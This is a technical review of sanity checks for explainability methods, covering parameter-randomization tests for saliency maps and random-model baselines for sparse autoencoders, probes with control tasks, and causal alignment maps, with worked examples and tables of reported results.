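The original test was not the best of the three for any group, but the gains over it are small, and Efficient MPRT has almost none on ImageNet. Reliability here means consistency, so it doesn't show that the methods with the best scores are more faithful.

A more serious problem is that neither revision randomizes the layers in order from the output down. Smooth MPRT starts with the layers nearest the input, and Efficient MPRT randomizes all layers at once. This addresses Binder and colleagues' complaint about lower layers left intact, but it also removes the comparison that exposed the best-supported fault of guided backpropagation, its insensitivity to the last layers. A method with this fault can do well on both revised tests if it responds to the early layers. Efficient MPRT is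 therefore a poor replacement for the original test, though it is a useful addition where random scores would otherwise come out best. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, at least pairs it with the random-logit test, which does depend on the last layer.

### Why there is no agreed pass mark

The amount a map must change to pass the test varies among researchers, from any change to as much as the difference between different patients' maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* requires that an attribution "should change substantially" but gives no number.

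There is no standard for what counts as low similarity, so researchers decide for themselves. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which looks for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, compared masks from a pretrained and a fully randomized network on 100 ImageNet images. The average Pearson correlation was 0.278 and the cosine similarity was 0.357. The overlap of the selected regions, divided by the total area they covered, was 0.042. The paper calls all three low. Two unrelated masks would also have an overlap of 0.042 if each covered about 8 percent of the image, so interpreting that figure requires knowing the size of the masks. Unrelated masks would have an average correlation below 0.278, so something in the image or the architecture still makes the masks alike.

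A common threshold would also have to specify the measure, because different measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* fully randomized a vision transformer and compared maps for 28 medical images. One of the methods compared, RISE, hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the class score for the part left visible.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
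|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Integrated gradients is the most sensitive to the weights by cosine similarity, and RISE is barely sensitive. The other two measures give exactly the reverse order. The results in *qZACH-ViT* therefore contradict its claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method under all its measures.

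RISE's two results are compatible. A RISE map is an average of random masks, so its scores are all positive and nearly equal, and cosine similarity mostly reflects this common level. The formula for unrelated positive maps, μ² / (μ² + σ²), gives a cosine similarity of 0.999 if the scores' standard deviation is about 3 percent of their mean. Rank correlation ignores the common level and compares only the small variations, which are also what a viewer sees once the software stretches the map to the full range of colors.

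That makes rank correlation the better measure here, but a low correlation doesn't show that RISE depends on the weights. With the 128 masks used in *qZACH-ViT*, the variations may be mostly chance. Even for trained networks, RISE's ranking of the image patches had a correlation of only 0.011 with the effect of covering each patch in turn, compared with 0.001 for random scores. If the trained network's map is already close to noise, its correlation with a second map would probably be low even if the weights hadn't changed. Comparing two RISE maps of the same network, made with different masks, would show how much of the change is chance.

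How the weights are randomized matters as much as the measure used to compare the maps. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, adapted RISE to explain why a model represents two inputs as similar, such as photographs of a bee and a fly. They hid random parts of the first picture, measured the distance between its representation and that of the second, and subtracted the masks that gave the smallest distances from those that gave the largest. For the randomization test, they shuffled the weights within the 16 layers of a VGG-16 and computed the rank correlation with the original map.

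| Layers shuffled | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade from the output | −0.27 | 0.28 |
| Cascade from the input | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| One layer at a time | 0.10 | 0.92 |

When Meijer and Bos shuffled one layer at a time, the correlation stayed above 0.5 for half of the layers. The other 15 layers were still trained in each case, so much of the original computation could survive, whereas the cascade destroys more of it at every step. They conclude that the map depends strongly on the model. This is reasonable as a yes-or-no answer, but the value of 0.92 has two possible explanations. Shuffling that layer may hardly have changed the distance between the two pictures, in which case the map should have stayed the same, or the distance may have changed without the map reflecting it. They don't report how much the distance changed, which is needed to decide between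 the two.

Their figures also come from a single pair of photographs. Each mask is an 8 by 8 grid, so a map has roughly 64 independent values, and two unrelated maps would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative. Small differences between the low values in the table therefore mean little.

### Competition among labels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the methods instead of the test. They drew gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 for several labels, and the 3 was clearly visible in every map. They reasoned that a pixel is weak evidence for the chosen label if it supports another label even more.

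Their rule makes the labels compete for each pixel. Let aᵢ(c) be the gradient times input score of pixel i for class c, and let y be the class to explain. The new map keeps the score aᵢ(y) in two cases:

- aᵢ(y) is positive and no other class gives the pixel a higher score.
- aᵢ(y) is negative and no other class gives it a lower score.

All remaining pixels get zero. As an example, the rule can be applied to an input of three pixels, x = (2, 1, 2), with two linear classes. The trained weights are (3, 1, −2) for class A and (1, 2, −1) for class B. The random weights are (1, −1, 2) for class A and (2, 1, −3) for class B.

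| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, scores for A | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Trained, scores for B | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Trained, A after competition | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Random, scores for A | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Random, scores for B | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| Random, A after competition | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The trained network gives A a higher total than B, 3 to 2. Pixel 2 supports A but supports B more, so the method removes it. Pixel 3 counts against both classes but more strongly against A, so the method keeps its score.

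With random weights, Gupta and Arora expect the map to go almost blank. Each of the k classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so they put the chance that the pixel drops out at 1 − 1/k. This leaves out the second way to win, by having the lowest score. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chosen class keeps a pixel with probability

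P = (2/k) × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

Whether the method passes the test depends partly on the number of classes. The share of the map that survives randomization is 0.2 percent for ImageNet's thousand classes, 20 percent for the ten digits of MNIST, and 75 percent for two classes. The ImageNet map does go nearly blank, but on a medical network that only distinguishes "pneumonia" from "no pneumonia", most of the map would survive and the input image would still be visible.

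More of the map should remain in a trained network because the scores aren't random. Each class's scores have to add up, at least approximately, to its logit, which is often two to four times as high for the predicted class as for the others. Each class also tends to concentrate its scores on a small part of the image. If that part is a fifth of the pixels, two classes would compete for only about 4 percent of the image.

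The experiments on VGG-19 agree with the prediction for a thousand classes. When Gupta and Arora randomized any single layer, including the last, their map of a bird went almost blank, while the ordinary gradient times input map still showed the bird. The digit also disappeared when they trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels. Competition between LRP maps greatly reduced the outline of the bird. They judged all of these results by eye. SSIM might well give a different result, since it scores two blank windows as identical.

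For gradient times input, this helps the viewer because the shape of the input no longer hides how the method reacts to the weights. The blank map is not evidence that the surviving pixels matter more to the trained network, because Gupta and Arora didn't remove those pixels and measure the effect. The rule can also delete pixels that do matter. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and fur that strongly supports "husky" disappears from the map if it supports a similar breed slightly more. The map is therefore closer to explaining why the network favors one breed over another than to explaining what a breed's score depends on.

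### Contrastive LRP

A year earlier, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had made a similar change to LRP. They found that its maps for the three most likely classes, and even for ten randomly chosen ones, were almost identical on three ImageNet networks. Their remedy is to draw a second map for the opposite of the class, for instance "not a zebra", and subtract it:

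R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite)

Gu and colleagues build the opposite of the chosen class either by dividing its score equally among all the other classes or by flipping the sign of the weights that lead to it. They report that the contrastive maps did better than ordinary LRP at locating objects and in a test that removes pixels.

Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not stop the signals from converging. LRP's positive rule still makes signals from different classes more alike as they pass down through the network, so subtracting them leaves only a small remainder. In the earlier two-pixel example, the maps for two classes after four layers were (41, 40) and (40, 41). Scaled to sum to 1, they differ by about 0.012 at each pixel. The formula gives (0.012, 0), and stretching the map for display gives (1, 0), which looks like a strong preference for the first pixel. After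 eight layers the difference is only 0.00015, but the displayed map is the same.

The remainder isn't necessarily wrong. For a given image, the positive rule is linear, so subtracting two maps is the same as sending one signal with positive and negative parts down through the same layers. Some information about the class can survive, which may be why the contrastive maps located objects better. But the picture doesn't show how weak the signal was.

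Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes a comparable change, but only at the last layer, where it subtracts the matrix calculated from the negated weights. Sixt and colleagues found that this also makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but that adding more fully connected layers would make them insensitive again.

Penalizing evidence that classes share can also produce misleading maps. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a hidden unit's relevance to zero, so the contrastive map attributes the output to the wrong input.

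### Designing a method for the test

A method designed to pass a test can do so without explaining anything. Suppose its map is random noise, generated with the network's weights as the seed. The map is then the same every time for the same network and completely different after a change to any layer. This method would get the best possible result in the original test, and checking for variation between runs wouldn't expose it. Smooth MPRT wouldn't either, because the noise is the same for every copy of the image, so averaging can't remove it. Efficient MPRT would give it a score near zero, but the designer could improve that score by setting most of the map's values to zero whenever the network is confident.

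Nobody would publish this method, but Binder and colleagues warn that ordinary tuning can also lead to noisier maps. A developer who chooses between versions of a method by entropy may instead be selecting the one that best copies the input on a random network. The tests can also conflict. Gupta and Arora's maps go almost blank on a random network with many classes. This looks like a success in the original test, but it would lower the entropy and so count against the method in Efficient MPRT. Gupta and Arora call for tests that are less disruptive than randomizing a layer or training on shuffled labels.

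Adding a second trained network as a control, as Zafar and colleagues did for text classifiers, would catch the method that returns seeded noise. Noise lowers the similarity to the second trained network as much as the similarity to a random one, so it can't create a gap between the two. But two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, and a faithful method would then show a smaller gap.

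## The same test applied to sparse autoencoders, probes and causal alignments

Saliency maps relate a model's output to its input. Much research on language models uses other tools to study what happens in between. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that a person can describe. A probe checks whether a property, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from that activity. A causal alignment matches parts of a network with the steps of an algorithm. All three are scored, and researchers have often taken a high score as a sign that the tool found something the model had learned.

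Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with a random network can also test this inference. The random network serves as a null model, which is known to lack the property researchers are looking for. If it scores as well as the trained model, a high score is not evidence of that property. Randomizing the model, the tool or the labels tests a different claim in each case.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

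At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers h, its activations. The single numbers are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites h as a combination of a few active features out of a very large number:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes how active each feature is, and σ sets most of these values to zero. In one common version, TopK, σ keeps only the k largest. Each column of the decoder W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the SAE adds up the directions of the active features to produce ĥ, its reconstruction of h. Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small while keeping few features active. This objective doesn't require the features to be meaningful. Researchers hope they will be, on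 the theory that the model represents many rarely used concepts in a smaller number of dimensions, which is called superposition.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model describe them. This model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "words about economic development". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict when the feature is active. In the version called fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the feature is active on those words. The score is 1 if the model ranks every correct marking above every incorrect one, and 0.5 if it guesses at random.

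### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model and trained a new SAE on it to test whether a high description score shows that the SAE has found features the model learned. They used open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer has activations, with 32 active per token, and they scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

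| Version of the model | Weights | Vector that represents each token at the input | Description scores for Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | well above chance |
| Randomized except embeddings | random | trained | similar to trained |
| Randomized throughout | random | random, but always the same for a given token | similar to trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | random, but always the same for a given token | similar to trained |
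| Noise control | trained | new random vector at every occurrence | near chance |

Heap and colleagues drew the weights of each matrix in the two "randomized" versions from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. The weights in the Step 0 version can be quite different in magnitude from the trained weights, and its results were a little further from the trained model's.

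The noise control keeps all the trained weights but removes the information about which token is which, and the description scores fall to chance. Scores stay high for the random models, which have no trained weights but keep that information. The description score therefore depends mainly on whether the activations encode which token is present, and hardly at all on whether the model has learned anything.

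On most measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, the trained and random models were also closer to each other than either was to the noise control. One common measure is how much the model's predictions get worse when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used for this comparison because a random model's predictions are useless either way.

### A measure that does separate them

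Heap and colleagues expected random models to have simpler features and checked this with entropy, the measure that Efficient MPRT applies to a map's scores. Here it measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens in the passages where the feature is most active. A feature active only on the word "tasks" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activity equally among "growth", "trade", "bank" and "investment" has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39.

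In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The sample features from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B fit this pattern, responding to single words such as "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". Some trained features also respond to a single word, such as "Security" in the first layer.

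Entropy alone isn't a measure of quality, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions failed to predict them. The trained model differed in that some of its features were active on many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted them well. In the random models, the more tokens a feature covered, the worse its description did. An average over all features hides this difference, because features that detect a single word are easy to describe and score well.

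### What a random language model still computes

The result may mean that the metrics fail, because they give an SAE high scores for features of a model that has learned nothing. It may also mean that the SAE correctly describes real structure that the random model gets from its input. For example, a feature labeled "tasks" in a random model is active on the word "tasks". Yona and Greenfeld make a similar point about images, that a random network may respond to the right object and a correct map should then show it.

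The readings are compatible, because the description score correctly measures whether a description predicts a feature's activity and fails only as evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues take roughly this position. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* but later changed the title to criticize the metrics, and they say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to how the descriptions were produced. The commenter also expects SAEs to learn features of the data rather than of the model.

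Simple algebra shows how structure can survive random weights. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few active concepts, x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Each concept has a new direction, a column of WD, but the list z is unchanged, so the same few concepts are active and an SAE can be used to look for them just as before. Transformers also have skip connections, which carry each token's vector past the random layers, much as Binder and colleagues described for image networks. This probably helps keep word identity easy to find in deep models.

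Random networks can also add structure. Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five concepts active at a time, and passed both this data and pure noise through a random two-layer network. Before the network, an SAE needed far fewer active features to describe the artificial data than the noise. Afterward, the gap was much smaller because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in Pythia. The single-word features in their samples point to preservation, since those features clearly follow the input.

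Heap and colleagues also cite evidence that conflicts with theirs. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This agrees with Heap and colleagues' results for the smallest Pythia models, whose random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The gap narrowed only as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one.

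Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful concepts in language are rare and tied to particular words, whereas a knight fork needn't be rare. Put more simply, no single move in a game record means "knight fork", so a network has to combine many moves to represent one, which a random network hasn't been trained to do. The chess result therefore suggests that a better test for language would score SAEs on concepts that can't be identified from any single token.

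### Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomized parts of the SAE. Their null models test another claim, that good scores show the SAE has learned the right features. They compared a fully trained SAE with three restricted ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
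- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that activates each feature is random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests. On interpretability, measured by automatic description, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best indicates a concept, such as a positive review, and measures how accurately it does so. The baselines scored 0.69 on this test and the trained SAEs 0.72. Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. Here the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

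The three figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with 160 features active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
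| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted SAE matches the trained one on everything. The frozen decoder is close on sparse probing but far behind on causal editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they aren't fully random. With completely random directions, the frozen decoder scored 0.669 on sparse probing.

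The scores should also be compared with guessing, which gives 0.5 in sparse probing. The trained SAE scores 0.221 above that, and the frozen decoder scores 0.192 above it, or 87 percent as much. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Causal editing also has a floor near 0.5, because its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one SAE collapsed to an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder on Gemma keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. On a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test was almost uninformative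 there.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in reconstruction and causal editing, so it matters a lot whether it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it does. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have n = 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least τ with a given concept's direction is at most exp(−nτ²/2). For τ = 0.8, this is about 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 features, practically none could start out close enough to a given concept's direction to reach it.

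But a direction can learn a lot without reaching the concept exactly. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f the direction of a real concept. In so many dimensions the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its similarity to the concept is 0.6, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore point its features well toward real concepts, and its encoder is free to learn without any restriction. Good results from this baseline show that high scores don't require an exact match with the model's concepts. They don't show that high scores are possible without learning.

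When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the scores fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 for sparse probing and from 0.728 to 0.681 for causal editing. Even at 0.95, a similarity of about 0.31 with a real concept is still possible. The other two baselines are cleaner null models because one part of each can't learn, and they do worse. With the frozen encoder, for example, only about 30 percent of features had a description score above 0.7.

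Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines as a group match it. The results still support a weaker but troubling conclusion, that an SAE with random parts can get scores that researchers would have accepted as good.

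An experiment on artificial data, where the true concepts are known, supports this conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 concept directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 concepts active on average, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true concepts, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design.

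### How reliable the SAE benchmarks are

A trained SAE and a random baseline can also tie because the test is too noisy to separate them. Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* SAEBench is the standard collection of tests and the source of Korznikov and colleagues' versions of sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

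| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Trained SAE minus baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic description | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | −0.01 |

The thresholds are only a rough guide because his SAE was a different one, though it was trained on the same layer of the same model. By these thresholds, the gap in automatic description is larger than the noise, but the gap in sparse probing isn't. Causal editing gives very stable results for a single SAE, but Korznikov and colleagues' scores varied by about 0.05 between SAEs trained from different seeds, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful.

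Two other tests in the collection delete features and measure the effect on a classifier. One checks whether this removes a planted bias, and the other checks whether it harms only the intended class. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either test. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual 5, though even this was poor at separating SAEs of similar design.

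An alternative test randomizes only the SAE's initialization and checks which features recur. This tests whether a feature comes from the model and its data or from one training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Deleting features that recurred in almost all the SAEs damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many features that rarely recurred.

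Recurrence is a limited test because an SAE can find real structure and divide it up differently each time. Features that rarely recurred still occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify another weakness that reconstruction hides. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active. Allowing 128 active features per token instead of 32 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase from 64.5 to 49.7 percent.

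### Probes and control tasks

The worry that a tool's results come from the tool rather than the model is older than SAEs, and researchers who use probes have discussed it in detail. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a fixed model's activations. The linear classifiers that Alain and Bengio trained on an untrained image network were probes. If a probe predicts parts of speech accurately, the model may represent them, or the probe may have learned them from its training labels.

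Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by randomizing the labels. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. "Run" might always be tag 14, whether it is a noun or a verb in the sentence. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word gets which. They define

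selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Unlike the label randomization test for saliency maps, which retrains the whole network on shuffled labels, this test leaves the network unchanged. The null model checks whether the probe's accuracy reflects the network's representation rather than the probe's own ability to memorize.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

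| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher at memorizing random tags. Its slightly better accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents more than the linear probe finds. Reducing the large probe to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task but made it much worse at memorizing.

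Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that processes the same word vectors. The null model is again a random network, and the comparison tests whether ELMo learned anything in training beyond what the word vectors already contain. The two tasks were labeling parts of speech and finding the word on which each word depends grammatically.

| Representation | Parts of speech, linear probe | Selectivity | Grammatical dependence, simple probe |
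|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

For parts of speech, the untrained network is nearly as good as ELMo. Most words usually have the same part of speech across sentences, so a probe gets far by recognizing the word, and the untrained network preserves word identity well. Predicting grammatical dependence requires the rest of the sentence, and ELMo does better there by up to ten points. As with SAEs, random language models do well where knowing the word is enough and badly where the answer depends on combining words. In an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman (2018), untrained networks also nearly matched trained ones on parts of speech, but fell clearly behind when the probe had too few training examples to see most words often enough to memorize them.

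### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. In a control task, "love" always has the same tag, while in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore to memorize a list of words and their tags, which isn't what a probe has to do for real language. A probe that scores low on the control task is bad at memorizing lists, but it could still learn grammar from its training labels.

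*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity contradicts other evidence. Its probe, which gives the language model the task as a prompt, reached 74.48 percent accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It would rank as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other experiments in the paper suggested that it learned the least on its own. The paper questions the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. A representation that makes words easy to recognize also makes the control task easier, so selectivity depends on the model as well.

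*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representation, rather than accuracy alone. A probe that has to memorize thousands of words needs a long code even if it is accurate. According to the paper, this measure avoids the tuning that ordinary probes need to become selective.

Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states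 at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, so position alone can't explain their success. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1, the average lead was 0.284 with a Llama model and 0.263 with a Qwen model.

### Causal alignments

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Causal alignments are meant to avoid this problem because the experimenter changes the activations and observes the output. The experimenter starts with an algorithm that might solve the task and looks for a part of the network that acts as one of the algorithm's intermediate variables.

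Take a task with four inputs, in which the correct output is "true" if the statements "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. An algorithm could first store the answer for a and b in a variable V, then compare it with the answer for c and d. The test of an alignment, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input such as (5, 5, 2, 3). V is true, the other pair is unequal, and the output is false.
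2. Run it on a source input such as (1, 4, 6, 6), where V is false.
3. Copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores V from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. With V now false and the other pair still unequal, the output changes to true.

If the network's output also changes to true, the intervention counts as a success. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the proportion of such interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

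The variable may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers usually train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rearranges the activations h into new coordinates. They replace some of the coordinates and convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the coordinates for V taken from φ(h_source))

Training adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the network's output agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The usual method uses a linear φ, a kind of rotation. This assumes that networks store variables along directions in activation space, but the definition of a causal alignment doesn't require φ to be linear.

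### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, when φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

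Roughly, φ can then identify the input from the activations, calculate V itself and store it in the coordinates that the experimenter will swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can write whatever activations make the rest of the network produce the required answer. The network only has to keep enough information in its activations to identify the input, and then turn the activations that φ⁻¹ writes into the answer.

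The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that φ can reach a high interchange-intervention accuracy even when the network doesn't. They trained φ on randomized networks to test whether high accuracy shows that a network implements the algorithm. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the kitchen, and Ben gave the cup to" with the right name. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Using flexible maps on untrained Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, they reached 100 percent accuracy, although untrained models can't do the task. On a small random network for the equality task above, the accuracy was over 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

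The two smallest Pythia models never learn the name task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. Their alignments were somewhat worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training makes these models' activations more uniform, so φ has more trouble recovering information from them. If so, the accuracy reflects how readable the input is, as Heap and colleagues' description scores do. Sutter and colleagues also prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly gives different activations to different inputs. A random language model therefore keeps essentially all the information in its input, and any test that allows an unrestricted reader will give a positive result whatever it is meant to detect.

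Less flexible maps gave more informative results. On the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer φ was nearly perfect throughout training. A linear φ approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly tracked the model's. This suggests that the model learns to store the order of the names linearly. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring the linear map, and even that map sometimes did better than the model, so it may also supply part of the solution.

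Sutter and colleagues call this problem a dilemma. With linear maps, researchers may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. With unrestricted maps, the test can't fail, and there is no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow in between. They note that probing researchers had the same argument about large and small probes and never settled it.

The formal definition of a causal alignment requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. An untrained model fails this requirement, so reporting the model's ordinary accuracy beside the intervention accuracy would expose the most extreme spurious alignments. It wouldn't expose cases where a flexible map aligns the algorithm with a trained network that solves the task by a different one.

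Testing the alignment map φ on new inputs is a stricter check. In the name task, φ did well on new sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model represents their order. Arora and colleagues (2024) also applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal alignments, which shows how well an alignment map can do on a task that there is no reason to expect the network to represent.

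## Which changes should alter an explanation and which should not

An explanation should change when what it is meant to explain changes, and stay the same otherwise. Randomization tests check only the first requirement, so a method that returns noise can pass them. A method that always returned the same picture would fail them but pass any test of the second requirement.

Adebayo and colleagues reject a method if its explanations stay the same despite a difference that matters for the task. The same reasoning determines whether each of the following changes should alter an explanation.

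| Change | Effect on what the network computes | What an attribution should do | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | destroys what it learned | change, unless the random network responds to the same parts of the image | the look of the map is no evidence of learning |
| Random weights in the last layers | makes the class scores meaningless | change, if it explains a class | the method can't show why the network preferred one class |
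| Training on shuffled labels | breaks the true link between images and labels | change, except where the network still needs the same parts to recognize the image | a plausible map doesn't show that the network learned the true link |
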